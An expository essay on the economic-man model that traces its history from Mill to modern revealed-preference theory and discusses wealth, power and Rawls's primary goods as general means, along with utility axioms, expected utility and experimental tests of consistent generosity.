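# Homo economicus: modelling agents as maximisers of wealth, power or utility

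## What economic man is and where the model came from

Economic man, or *homo economicus*, is a model of a person as a rational maximiser, someone who always chooses the available option that yields the most wealth or, in later versions, the most utility (a number that represents how highly the person ranks each option). Economists developed the model in the nineteenth century to reason about wages, profits and rents. Economists and many political theorists still use later versions of it to predict how people will respond to prices, taxes and laws. The model includes very little about the person and doesn't specify what they want the wealth for.

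### A prediction about windows

The English window tax shows how much such a thin description can predict. From 1747, Parliament charged nothing on the windows of houses with nine or fewer, but sixpence for every window in houses with ten to fourteen. A tenth window therefore cost a household sixty pence, or five shillings, when the average income was a little under twenty pounds a year. The rate rose again at the fifteenth and twentieth windows. If people preferred more money to less, and at least some of them valued a tenth window at less than five shillings, then unusually many houses should have had nine, fourteen or nineteen windows, and few should have had just over those numbers.

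Schwab and Oates (2014), in *The Window Tax*, checked this against tax records for 493 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the Shropshire town of Ludlow. Nine windows were found in 18.9% of the houses, while 4.3% had eight and 4.3% had ten. Houses with fourteen windows were about eleven times as common as houses with fifteen. In 1761 Parliament began to tax houses with eight or nine windows as well. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 28.2% had exactly seven, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different counties, so some of that increase may reflect different housing. Different housing is less likely to explain a national figure that Schwab and Oates take from the historian M. Dorothy George. The number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven windows fell by nearly two-thirds when the tax was extended to them in 1766.

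The prediction is the same whatever these households did with the five shillings, whether they drank the money, put it towards a dowry or gave it to the parish poor. It also doesn't depend on whether blocking up windows was wise. People did so even though physicians blamed the lack of ventilation for outbreaks of typhus and dysentery.

### What the model consists of

An agent is anyone or anything that acts for a purpose. An end is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a means is something it wants for the sake of something else. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. A miser who bricks up windows to hoard coins can therefore be as rational in this sense as a parent who does it to pay for a child's schooling.

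An idealisation is a deliberately false or incomplete description that a theorist uses to make a problem easier to reason about. Schwab and Oates built one to estimate the cost of the window tax. They simulated 1,000 consumers, each of whom chooses the number of windows, from none to sixty, that brings the greatest net benefit. None of them chooses ten, because anyone willing to pay the tax does better with a few more. Some real households did have exactly ten, perhaps because they liked the extra window or had not yet had it bricked up. The simulation still comes close to the real share of nine-window houses (21.9% against 18.9%), but this is weak evidence for it because the economists chose its settings to fit that figure, among others.

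Economic man has three parts:

- The theorist leaves the agent's ends blank.
- The theorist assumes that every agent wants some neutral means-value, which is something wanted because it serves almost any end, such as money or power.
- The theorist assumes that the agent maximises, always taking the available option that ranks highest.

The model needs each of its parts. Blank ends alone give an observer no way to predict what people will do, so the model adds a means-value, something people want whatever their ends are. Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist of the early nineteenth century, thought money was the only object of universal desire because "money is abstract wealth", which its owner can turn to ambition, idleness or charity. But someone who merely likes money may or may not brick up a window to save five shillings, so the model also needs the maximising rule to give a definite prediction.

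### Mill's definition

Nearly all later argument about economic man goes back to an 1836 essay by the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill on the definition and method of political economy, then the name for economics. In the essay, which he reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), Mill says that political economy treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will best obtain it. By wealth he meant everything useful or agreeable except what people can have in unlimited quantity without labour.

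Besides the desire for wealth, Mill included two motives that he called counter-motives: aversion to labour, and the desire to enjoy costly indulgences now instead of later. He kept these and dropped the rest because other desires conflict with the pursuit of wealth only occasionally, whereas these two always impede it. His economic man therefore prefers more wealth to less, but his dislike of work and his impatience keep him from working every waking hour or saving every penny.

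Mill's definition describes a person who seeks the greatest amount of goods for the smallest amount of labour. Taken literally, it is impossible to satisfy, because the way to minimise labour is to do none. The definition needs a rate of exchange between labour and wealth, which Mill didn't give. Later economists supplied one and changed the model in doing so.

Mill bluntly denied that economic man was realistic, writing that no political economist "was ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". He compared the definition with the geometer's line, which has length but no breadth and which no one has ever drawn. In his view, economists study one motive in isolation because several causes acting together are too tangled to yield general laws, and then correct the result for any other motives involved. Schwab and Oates, for example, mention householders who deliberately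 had many windows to display their wealth. An economist following Mill's method would work out how people would respond to the window tax if they cared only about saving money, and then make an allowance for these householders. Mill also limited the method to areas of life in which wealth is the main and acknowledged aim. He regretted that treatises did not print the definition on their first page, as Euclid did with his definition of a line, because readers would then be less likely to forget that it was a definition.

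Many readers did forget, or never knew. Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, describes how early critics attacked Mill for inventing a monomaniac who cared only about piling up money, when Mill's figure also wanted leisure, luxury and sexual relations. (The last of these seems to come in with the growth of population, which the essay treats as one of the few cases where economists build a correction into the theory itself.)

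The more common charge was that economic man is selfish, but Mill's definition does not include selfishness. Mill specified that a person wants wealth and left open for whom, so the definition covers someone saving for a daughter, a church or a yacht. Richard Whately, who taught Senior, argued that wealth has no more necessary connection with covetousness than with charity, since both virtue and vice require resources. The mistake is easy to understand, because Mill assigned affection, conscience and the sense of duty to a different branch of the study of mind, and the two motives he included alongside the desire for wealth both concern the agent's own comfort. The resulting description looks like a selfish man, although Mill had only left his other motives undiscussed.

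### How critics named the figure and economists changed it

Mill never used the phrase "economic man". The American economist Francis Amasa Walker used it in an 1874 book review, where he complained mildly that Mill's later writings did not keep to Mill's own definition. The Latin name came from a harsher critic, the French Catholic economist Claudio Jannet. He wrote in 1878 that *homo economicus* was like Rousseau's natural man and had never existed, and he thought economists should study the family instead of the isolated individual. Historians were slow to find Jannet's use of the phrase. Persky traced it only to 1906, and *Requiem for Homo Economicus* (O'Boyle, 2007) traced it to 1889. Critics in the 1870s also accused economists of treating people as egoists. In Germany Adolf Held, the secretary of an association of social reformers, demanded that economists give up the premise that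 egoism alone moves people in economic life, a premise Mill did not share.

While critics were finding a name for Mill's figure, William Stanley Jevons changed its aim from wealth to pleasure. "To maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics", he wrote in *The theory of political economy*, first published in 1871. Mill had treated aversion to labour as an exception to the desire for wealth, without a rate at which one could be traded for the other. Jevons treated wealth as one source of pleasure and labour as a source of pain, so the two could be weighed on the same scale. In his account, a person works until the pain of a little more labour equals the pleasure of what it would earn.

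With pleasure as the thing to maximise, the question of whose pleasure could no longer stay open. Francis Edgeworth answered it in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he laid down as the first principle of economics "that every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Critics have quoted the line ever since. They less often quote a passage higher up the same page, in which Edgeworth allowed that a real agent might be neither a pure egoist nor a pure utilitarian (someone who gives everyone's happiness equal weight) but a mixture, for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". In modern symbols, such an agent maximises

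$$U = H_{\text{own}} + \lambda H_{\text{others}}$$

where $H$ stands for happiness and $\lambda$ is 0 for the egoist, 1 for the utilitarian and something in between for the mixed character. Edgeworth set $\lambda$ at zero for economics. He was candid about what the picture of man as a "pleasure machine" was for: it might justify the use of mechanical terms and mathematics in social science. He also remarked that the reasoning extended beyond the commercial struggle for wealth to the political struggle for power.

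The Italian economist Maffeo Pantaleoni adopted the Latin name in 1889 and, unlike Jannet, meant it as praise. He thought economic man existed, or soon would, because natural selection removes creatures whose pleasures do not help to keep them alive, so pursuing pleasure and pursuing survival must converge. He called hermits and altruists "anti-economic" and expected evolution to eliminate them. His friend Vilfredo Pareto disagreed, writing to him in 1891 that no such being existed in nature and that people who buy and sell act more from habit than from calculation.

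Pareto's own solution, reached by 1900, was to stop asking about motives. An ascetic might prefer ten strokes of the whip to a good dinner. Pantaleoni had to class this man as a deviation, and a follower of Jevons would have to maintain that the whip gives him more pleasure. For Pareto it was enough that he chooses the whip. *Homo economicus* became a machine that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson reduced the requirement to a condition that an observer could check: someone who picks A when B is available must not pick B on another occasion when A is available. People who meet conditions of this kind behave as if they were maximising something, though the observer need not know what, or whether they are really maximising.

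### Three agents under one name

By the middle of the twentieth century, "economic man" covered three different agents. Mill's wealth-seeker wants more wealth, for purposes the theorist leaves open. Edgeworth's self-interested agent aims only at his own benefit. The merely consistent agent, derived from Pareto and Samuelson, may want anything as long as his choices do not contradict one another.

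The three versions differ even in ordinary cases. A householder in 1750 who bricks up his tenth window and gives the five shillings he saves in tax to the poor could be a wealth-seeker, since that model covers how people get money and not what they do with it afterwards. He could not be a self-interested agent unless the gift earned him gratitude or a good name. Another householder pays the tax because he likes a bright parlour. He serves his own interest but loses money, and Mill could admit him only under the heading of costly indulgence. A third pays it so that a lodger's sick child can have air, which neither the wealth-seeker nor the self-interested agent would do. All three householders fit the version that requires only consistency. To fall outside it, a householder would have to do something like brick up the window one year and open it the next when nothing relevant had changed.

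The economist Marek Hudík, in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus* (the second name means "straw man"), argues that selfishness was never the core of the model. The argument holds for Mill and for economics since Pareto, but it is too strong for the 1870s and 1880s. Hudík acknowledges that Edgeworth, Jevons and others tied economics to selfishness, but he plays them down because other approaches soon replaced theirs. Even so, a principle that a leading theorist puts first was part of the model for as long as he and his readers used it.

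Some later economists kept the agent fairly selfish so that the theory would not be true by definition. The Nobel-winning economist George Stigler described economic man as striving for his own welfare and that of his family and a small circle of associates. He worried that if any motive can count towards a person's utility, then whatever anyone does will count as maximising it. Hudík replies that the consistent version can still fail, because people can make inconsistent choices, but he concedes that testing for this is hard and that a defender can always reinterpret the results. He also concedes that economists have to assume what people want whenever they apply the model to a real case, and that this assumption probably provides almost all of the explanation.

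The window tax illustrates this. Nobody could have predicted from consistency alone that so many houses would have nine windows, because a household that steadily prefers ten windows and a tax bill is as consistent as one that prefers nine and no bill. To make that prediction, an economist had to assume that people wanted to keep their money, but not that they were selfish. An economist who answers the charge of selfishness by claiming to assume only consistency, and then goes back to forecasting what people will do for money, is using a different model of the agent from the one they defended.

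## Wealth, power and other goods that everyone is assumed to want

It is fairly safe to assume that householders want to keep their money, because money helps with almost anything they might want to do. This makes it the standard example of a neutral means-value. Theorists who study politics or justice instead of markets have proposed others, such as power, or a longer list that includes rights and opportunities. None of these is as good an example as money, and even money is not neutral for some people or in some situations.

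### What makes a good useful for almost any end

A neutral means-value must serve most ends and also convert into other things. Bread serves most ends, since everyone must eat, but it doesn't qualify because a person with enough of it gains nothing from more unless they can sell it. A theorist must also be able to measure a neutral means-value, or nobody could tell which of two options gives the agent more of it. It must never be too plentiful either, since people don't change their plans to get more air, even though air serves more ends than money does.

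James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, traced government to scarcity. In his encyclopaedia article on government, excerpted by Liberty Fund, he reasoned that people would have had nothing to quarrel over if nature had supplied enough of everything they desire.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought money met these conditions better than anything else could. A tool outlasts the purpose it was made for, and the more uses it has, the more it is worth. In *Philosophy of money*, Simmel described money as the tool with the greatest possible number of uses. A worker can rarely move a skill from one trade to another, whereas an investor can nearly always move capital, though perhaps at a loss. Fish caught in summer spoils by the next day and furs are no use until winter, but money is equally useful at any time. Its only quality is its amount. As for scarcity, Simmel observed that the desire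 for food is intense but soon satisfied, while the desire for luxuries is less urgent but has no limit. Money buys both, so people want it urgently and without limit.

Simmel also held that a sum of money is worth more than any single thing it can buy, because the owner can choose what to buy. This choice has value when the owner doesn't yet know what they will need. Suppose someone is equally likely to need a coat or medicine next month. Each costs £10, and each brings 10 units of benefit if needed and none if not. A voucher for the coat is then worth 5 units on average, while £10 in cash is worth 10 because it can buy whichever is needed. People who are unsure of their future ends therefore have a reason to want money now. Similarly, a theorist who doesn't know people's ends has a reason to assume that they want money.

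### Why more money never leaves a buyer worse off

Economists can prove a version of this claim without knowing anything about a person's ends. Let $x$ be a bundle of goods, $p$ the list of their prices and $p \cdot x$ the total cost of the bundle. Someone with income $m$ can afford any bundle that costs $m$ or less. If $u(x)$ is the utility the person assigns to a bundle, the best they can do is

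$$v(m) = \max\{\,u(x) : p \cdot x \le m\,\}$$

If income rises from $m$ to $m'$, the person can still afford every bundle they could before, as well as some new ones. The best bundle in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, so $v(m') \ge v(m)$ for any utility function $u$.

Take three people who want quite different things, in a town where a loaf costs £1 and a book costs £5:

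| Person | What the person wants | Best result on £10 a week | Best result on £20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | As many books as possible | 2 books | 4 books |
| Almsgiver | To hand out as many loaves as possible | 10 loaves | 20 loaves |
| Hermit | Seven loaves a week and nothing else | 7 loaves | 7 loaves |

The scholar and the almsgiver gain from the extra £10, but the hermit neither gains nor loses. The argument therefore proves only that more money does no harm, whereas economic man is supposed to want more. Economists fill this gap by assuming non-satiation, which means that for any bundle a person has, there is another close to it that they would prefer. Then $v$ strictly rises with income. Non-satiation is a very weak assumption, but it is still about people's ends, and the hermit doesn't satisfy it.

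The proof also assumes that prices stay the same when the person's income changes. The person must care about what they buy and not about the income itself, must be free to leave money unspent, and must pick the best option available.

### Power as a general means

Two centuries before Mill's essay on economic man, Thomas Hobbes described a more general good than money. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a person's power as "his present means to obtain some future apparent good". An apparent good is whatever seems good to that person, and Hobbes denied that there is any final aim or greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers had written about. He counted strength, eloquence, good looks, reputation, friends and luck as power. He counted riches only if their owner was generous with them, because a rich man who gives freely gains friends and servants, while one who gives nothing attracts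 envy and becomes prey.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". The reason he gave was insecurity rather than greed, since people can't be sure of keeping what they need to live well without acquiring more. *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, which he wrote eleven years earlier, relied more on psychology. It argued that delight lies in advancing, so people who reach the top in one kind of power start on another, as Nero took up music and Commodus took up fighting as a gladiator. The argument from insecurity is more useful to a theorist because it also covers people with modest wants, who still have to think about what their neighbours could take.

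James Mill called wealth and power "the means to the ends of human desire" and inferred that every party in a government would try to get as much of both as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* traces this to his view that people want happiness for as little effort as they can manage, and so will live off the labour of others if nobody stops them. Mill argued that a king could never have enough wealth or power, because he always wants more obedience and has to buy it or frighten people into it. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, a fierce critic of Mill, replied in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays* that a king could have his fill of bodily pleasures at a cost the poorest community would hardly notice. But he admitted that desires arising from taste, display and affection have no such limit.

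Hans Morgenthau made power the basis of a theory of international relations. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he wrote that states have various ultimate aims, including security, prosperity and the spread of a faith, but that power is always their immediate aim. An analyst who knows nothing of a foreign minister's private motives can therefore try to follow the minister's reasoning by asking which course would add to the state's power. Morgenthau called this "interest defined in terms of power" and compared it with the economist's interest defined as wealth. Like John Stuart Mill, he knew he was describing an abstraction. He wrote that someone who was only "political man" would be a beast, and that real people are also partly economic, moral and religious.

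### Macaulay on measuring power

A theorist who says that states or rulers maximise power needs some way to tell when they have more of it. Macaulay thought this was often impossible. James Mill had argued that a king and an aristocracy could not share a government, because they could do so only if their powers were exactly equal. Mill said that the odds against this were infinite, since there is no criterion for equality, and that the stronger party would take from the weaker until it had everything. Macaulay replied that if nobody can tell when two powers are equal, nobody can tell which is greater either, so Mill had no right to talk about the stronger party.

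He thought that some powers can be compared. Two men can race or lift weights, and two electors with one vote each have equal voting power. The difficulty is in comparing powers of different kinds. A famous boxer has the greatest bodily power in England for boxing, and an agile harlequin has the greatest for pantomime, but it is nonsense to ask which has more power in general. Similarly, France had more people and a larger army than England, while England had more capital and a larger fleet. England was more powerful for an expedition to Rio de Janeiro and France for a war on the Danube, but neither could have kept the other in subjection for a month.

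This is a serious problem for anyone who leaves the agent's ends blank. Suppose an analyst scores a country's power as

$$P = \alpha \times \text{army} + \beta \times \text{fleet}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on where the country intends to fight. An analyst who has deliberately said nothing about the country's purposes has no basis for choosing the weights, and can rank two countries only when one has at least as much of everything as the other. Morgenthau had the same problem. He listed eight or nine elements of national power, depending on the edition, from geography to the quality of diplomacy. He warned against judging a nation by any one of them, but had no formula for adding them up.

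Money largely escapes the objection because markets supply the weights. A frigate and a regiment both have a price, but it reflects what they cost, not what they could do on the Danube. Hobbes had suggested pricing power directly, by defining a man's worth as whatever others would give for the use of his power. He added that a good general fetches a high price in wartime and a low one in peace. His measure gives a single number, but that number changes with what people need.

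### When more is not better

Some people refuse money altogether. Simmel describes the rules of the earliest Buddhist communities, in which a monk who accepted gold or silver had to do penance. The community then passed the money to a friendly layman to buy necessities. If no layman was nearby, a monk whom the others trusted to be free of desire threw it away. On the budget argument, these rules make no sense, since the monks could have kept the money and not spent it.

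Simmel explains why they might not have trusted themselves to do that. Money can be used at any moment, so it is the worst temptation in a moment of weakness. A monk who expects to be tempted doesn't expect to pick the option he now thinks best, so the proof doesn't apply to him. The early Franciscans present a different difficulty because, according to Simmel, they loved poverty for its own sake. Their utility depended on how little they owned as well as on what they consumed, so for them $v$ falls as $m$ rises.

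The miser reverses the Franciscan's attitude, but Simmel thought the same mental process produced both. People have limited attention, and they can usually best reach a distant goal by concentrating on the next step as if it were the goal. If they do this long enough, they can lose sight of the original goal. Money is especially likely to replace the ends it was meant to serve because it is a means to so many of them. A theorist who only wants to know how people earn can mostly ignore this change. But the theorist will be wrong about what a miser does with the money, and can no longer call money neutral for the miser, who now values it as an end.

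Having less to spend can also help in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argued that a bargainer may gain by limiting his own options. Suppose a buyer values a horse at £200, and the seller has no other customer and would accept anything over £100. If the buyer arrives with £300 visible, they might settle at about £150. If he leaves most of it at home, and the seller can see that he has £110 and no way to get more that day, the price cannot go above £110. The seller still gains by selling, and the buyer pays at least £40 less. The budget argument fails here because it relies on a fixed price, and this price depends on how much the buyer can spend. Having more to spend can also get a buyer better terms. Simmel noticed that merchants supplied wealthy customers more cheaply and more reliably than poor ones.

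Another limit appears when everyone pursues the same good. In his early book, Hobbes defined power as the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If one country has 100 warships and its rival has 80, the first has an excess of 20. If both build 50 more, the excess is still 20 and both have paid for the ships. Each may have had good reason to build, because it would have been worse off if only the other had built. On this definition, the two countries cannot both become more powerful relative to each other, which helps explain why Hobbes thought that competition for riches, honour and command leads to war.

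Wealth is less of a contest, because a society can produce more goods. More money alone would not let everyone buy more. If everybody's income doubled while the supply of goods stayed the same, prices would tend to double too, and people could afford only the same bundles as before, since $2p \cdot x \le 2m$ is equivalent to $p \cdot x \le m$. Some purchases are also worth having only because others can't afford them. Simmel gives the example of streetcars in some cities that had a more expensive class with no better seats. Passengers paid the higher fare to be separated from people who paid less.

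### Rawls's primary goods

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted a list of such goods for a different purpose. He was not trying to predict what people will chase. He needed a public standard for deciding who is worse off, in a society whose members disagree about what makes life worth living. In his essay "Social unity and primary goods", from the collection edited by Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he gives the list under five headings:

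- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth

Rawls imagined representatives who choose principles of justice in what he called the original position, without knowing the religion, tastes or plans of the citizens they represent. So they compare principles by how securely each one provides everybody with primary goods, which people are assumed to want whatever their plans.

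Only income and wealth, which Rawls calls all-purpose means with an exchange value, meet all the conditions for a neutral means-value. Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, reports an objection by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that people cannot possess rights in the way they possess money. Rights regulate how people deal with one another, and people enjoy them only by exercising them. Piper thinks primary goods are publicly quantifiable in general terms, but a theorist who wants a single figure still has to weigh an office against an income, which is Macaulay's problem of the army and the fleet. In the 1982 essay Rawls mostly avoids this by comparing people on income and wealth alone, once institutions have secured equal liberties and fair opportunity. He does rank some of the goods, putting liberty first, and he can do so because he makes some assumptions about people's ends. He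 attributes to every citizen an interest in acting justly and an interest in forming, revising and pursuing a view of the good life.

Critics doubted early on that the list was neutral. Thomas Nagel argued in a 1973 review that primary goods are not equally valuable for all ways of life. They suit someone who wants to follow an individual path without interference, but are much less useful to someone who thinks a good life requires a particular kind of society, with shared aims and certain economic relations between its members. In the same year Adina Schwartz gave the example of a socialist who thinks that people realise themselves through their work and that too much wealth would damage such a life, and who therefore has no reason to prefer more wealth to less.

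Rawls had already given a partial answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he pointed out that nobody has to accept a larger share if they don't want it. That works for the solitary ascetic, but not for Nagel's communal believer or Schwartz's socialist, who may care as much about how rich and acquisitive their neighbours are as about their own share. In 1975 Rawls added that churches and other associations need funds too, so wanting money does not make someone an individualist. This is true, but a well-funded congregation still does not have the society that Nagel's believer wants.

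By 1982 Rawls had changed the basis of his argument. In a footnote, he says that *A Theory of Justice* was ambiguous about whether the list of primary goods rested on social theory alone or on a particular conception of the person, and he chooses the latter. He now denies that primary goods are whatever a historical survey might show to be useful for the ends people usually have. In his view, a just society need not help people pursue every end, such as oppressing others, and the list is adequate if it allows a wide range of worthwhile lives. This is a reasonable position for a theory of justice, but it concedes much of what Nagel had said about neutrality. Economists cannot use this defence, because a prediction about what people will do for money depends on what they actually want.

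The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that if income is the measure, a person content with milk, bread and beans counts as no better off than someone on the same income who is miserable without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls accepted this consequence. He replied that citizens have some part in forming their own tastes, and that it would be unfair to spare people who have not adjusted their tastes to their means by giving less to those who have.

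This reply does not answer Amartya Sen, who argued in his lecture "Equality of What?", published in 1980, that people differ in what they can do with the same goods for reasons they did not choose. A person who cannot walk may need a large part of their income to get around, and will achieve less with the rest than a neighbour on the same pay. Sen thought a theory of justice should look at what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. The budget argument does not meet his objection, because it compares one person at two incomes rather than two people at the same income. Rawls set the hard cases aside by assuming that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and he hoped that legislators could settle what to spend on ordinary illness and accidents. If even that proved unworkable, he wrote, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned.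 He thought special medical needs would require a different or broader notion, and suggested that Sen's capabilities might provide it.

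## What it means to maximise

Economic man wants money or some other general means, and he also maximises. Since Pareto and Samuelson, economists have taken maximising to mean choosing consistently, which need not involve any calculation. They set conditions on a person's preferences (how the person ranks options) and prove that a utility function, which gives each option a number, can describe anyone who meets those conditions.

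### From a ranking to a number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. To give the holidays utilities, a theorist needs the person's preferences to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they find A at least as good as C.

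If both conditions hold and the list is finite, the theorist can find the numbers by counting. Each option's number is how many options, including itself, the person thinks are no better than it. If someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, Cardiff gets 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1. The preferred option always has the higher number, so a person who follows their ranking is maximising utility.

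The method fails if either condition is missing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need numbers with $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible. And if someone can't compare two holidays at all, no pair of numbers can represent that, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

This kind of utility is called ordinal because it records only the order. The numbers 1, 2 and 1,000 represent the same person's preferences as well as 1, 2 and 3 do, so the gaps between them mean nothing. Averages mean nothing either. Utilities of 2 and 4 have a higher average than 0 and 5, but relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the order the same and gives the second pair the higher average. Ordinal utility can't show that one person enjoys Cardiff more than another does, or explain why a person wants to go there.

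Current textbooks often blur the difference between ranking an option highest and expecting the most satisfaction from it. Ianulardo and Stella, in *Theoretical and ethical reductionism and the neglect of subjectivity in economics*, quote one from 2020 in which the consumer seeks "maximum satisfaction, or well-being, or utility, as the concept is variously called". That was roughly Jevons's view, but it doesn't follow from the modern definition of utility. Someone who goes to Cardiff to nurse a sick aunt may expect a miserable week and still rank going highest.

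### Choosing between gambles

Most real choices involve chance, and ordinal utilities are no help in weighing a good chance of one thing against a small chance of another. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative numbers by asking people about lotteries. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75. The theorist can still choose the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the traveller's preferences now determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

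Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind exist if, and only if, the person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and also satisfy two further axioms:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some mixture of chances of A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the person finds B at least as good as A, they also find a lottery that offers B at least as good as one that offers A in its place with the same probability, when the two lotteries are otherwise identical.

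Such a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the prizes weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(o_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of prize $o_k$. Continuity strikes many people as wrong when one of the prizes is death, since they say they would never risk their lives for $10. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

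A maximiser of expected utility need not maximise expected wealth. Suppose two people each have £100, and each can take either £1,125 for certain or an even chance of £2,400 or nothing. One maximises expected wealth. The other has a utility equal to the square root of her wealth, so each extra pound matters less to her than the one before. The first takes the gamble because its average payoff is £1,200, while the second takes the certain £1,125 because it gives her a utility of 35, compared with an expected utility of 30 from the gamble.

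| | £1,125 for certain | Even chance of £2,400 or nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-maximiser (average wealth) | £1,225 | (£2,500 + £100) ÷ 2 = £1,300 | The gamble |
| Utility-maximiser (average of square roots) | 35 | (50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30 | The certain sum |

Both people satisfy all four axioms and differ only in their attitude to risk. An economist who explains the second person's caution by her square-root utility has only redescribed it, because her choices between gambles are the evidence for the function. But once the economist has settled on the function, it predicts her choices about other gambles. If it is right, she will keep refusing until the prize reaches £3,500, when the average of the square roots is also 35.

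### Testing for maximising at the shops

Economists can't observe a ranking directly, but they can observe what people buy. In revealed preference analysis, they infer that a shopper likes the basket she bought at least as much as any other she could have afforded. If another basket would have cost less, they infer that she strictly prefers the one she bought, because otherwise she could have taken the cheaper one and spent the change on something more. Here is a shopper whose purchases make no sense on these assumptions:

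| | Loaf | Cheese | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 a shopper chose the first basket although the second was £2 cheaper, so she must prefer the first. In week 2 she chose the second although the first was cheaper, which implies the opposite preference. Each basket would need a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

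The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to chains of any length. Let $p^t$ be the prices in week $t$ and $x^t$ the basket bought that week. Basket $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^s$ if $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s$, and strictly revealed preferred if the left side is larger. GARP forbids any chain in which the first basket is revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third and so on, while the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

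Anyone who maximises a utility that rises with the amount of goods will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out a proof. For any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP, an economist can find a utility level $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ (roughly, the value of an extra pound) for each week, such that for every pair of weeks

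$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\,(p^t \cdot x^s - p^t \cdot x^t)$$

The economist can use these numbers to construct a continuous, increasing utility function that the purchases maximise. For the shopper above, no such numbers exist, because the inequalities would require $u^2 \le u^1 - 2\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 2\lambda^2$, making each utility level lower than the other.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that many different utility functions can fit the same purchases, so a shopper who passes the test has not revealed what she wants in any detail. The test also assumes non-satiation, which rules out people like the hermit who wanted only seven loaves. Without that assumption, an economist could explain any purchases by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between all baskets.

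A shopper can fail the test by a little or a lot. Afriat's measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is roughly the share of her budget that an economist can count before her choices contradict each other. It equals 1 for a consistent shopper and 0.8 for this one. Her inconsistency also costs her money, and a trader could exploit it with a scheme like one in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024). He starts with the first basket, sells it to her in week 1 for £10 and buys the second basket in the market for £8. In week 2 he sells her the second basket for £10 and buys back the first for £8. He then has the basket he started with and £4 more. But if she had guests in week 1 who loved cheese, she has made no mistake, because her tastes changed and the test assumes that they stayed the same.

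### Generous people who maximise

GARP does not require the goods to be for the buyer. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used this to test whether generosity is consistent. In a series of decisions, 176 economics students each divided tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. Each token was worth between one and four points, often more to one student than to the other, and each point was worth ten cents. In one decision a student had 40 tokens, worth three points each if kept and one if given away. In another the values were reversed. Most students made eight decisions and the rest made eleven. The experimenters then carried out one of each student's decisions, chosen at random, and paid the students accordingly.

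The price of giving therefore varied, and the students responded to it, giving away an average of 8 of the 40 tokens when the price was high and 12.8 when it was low. Eighteen students violated at least one revealed preference axiom, but most of them would have satisfied them all after a tiny change to one choice. Only three had an efficiency index below 0.95, the economists' threshold for a serious violation.

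Such a high pass rate would mean little if people choosing at random usually passed too. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 such people, and 78% violated the axioms over the eight decisions and 95% over the eleven.

The consistent students wanted quite different things. Write $\pi_s$ for a student's own payoff and $\pi_o$ for the other student's. Three simple utility functions exactly fitted 43% of the students:

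| What the student did | Utility function | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | $\pi_s$ | 40 |
| Made both payoffs equal | $\min(\pi_s, \pi_o)$ | 25 |
| Gave each token to whoever would get more for it | $\pi_s + \pi_o$ | 11 |

If money replaces happiness, the students in the top row are Edgeworth's egoist ($\lambda = 0$) and those in the bottom row are his utilitarian ($\lambda = 1$). The students who equalised payoffs don't fit his formula at any value of $\lambda$, but they also maximise something. So maximising doesn't imply selfishness, and someone who gives money away can be as consistent as someone who keeps it.

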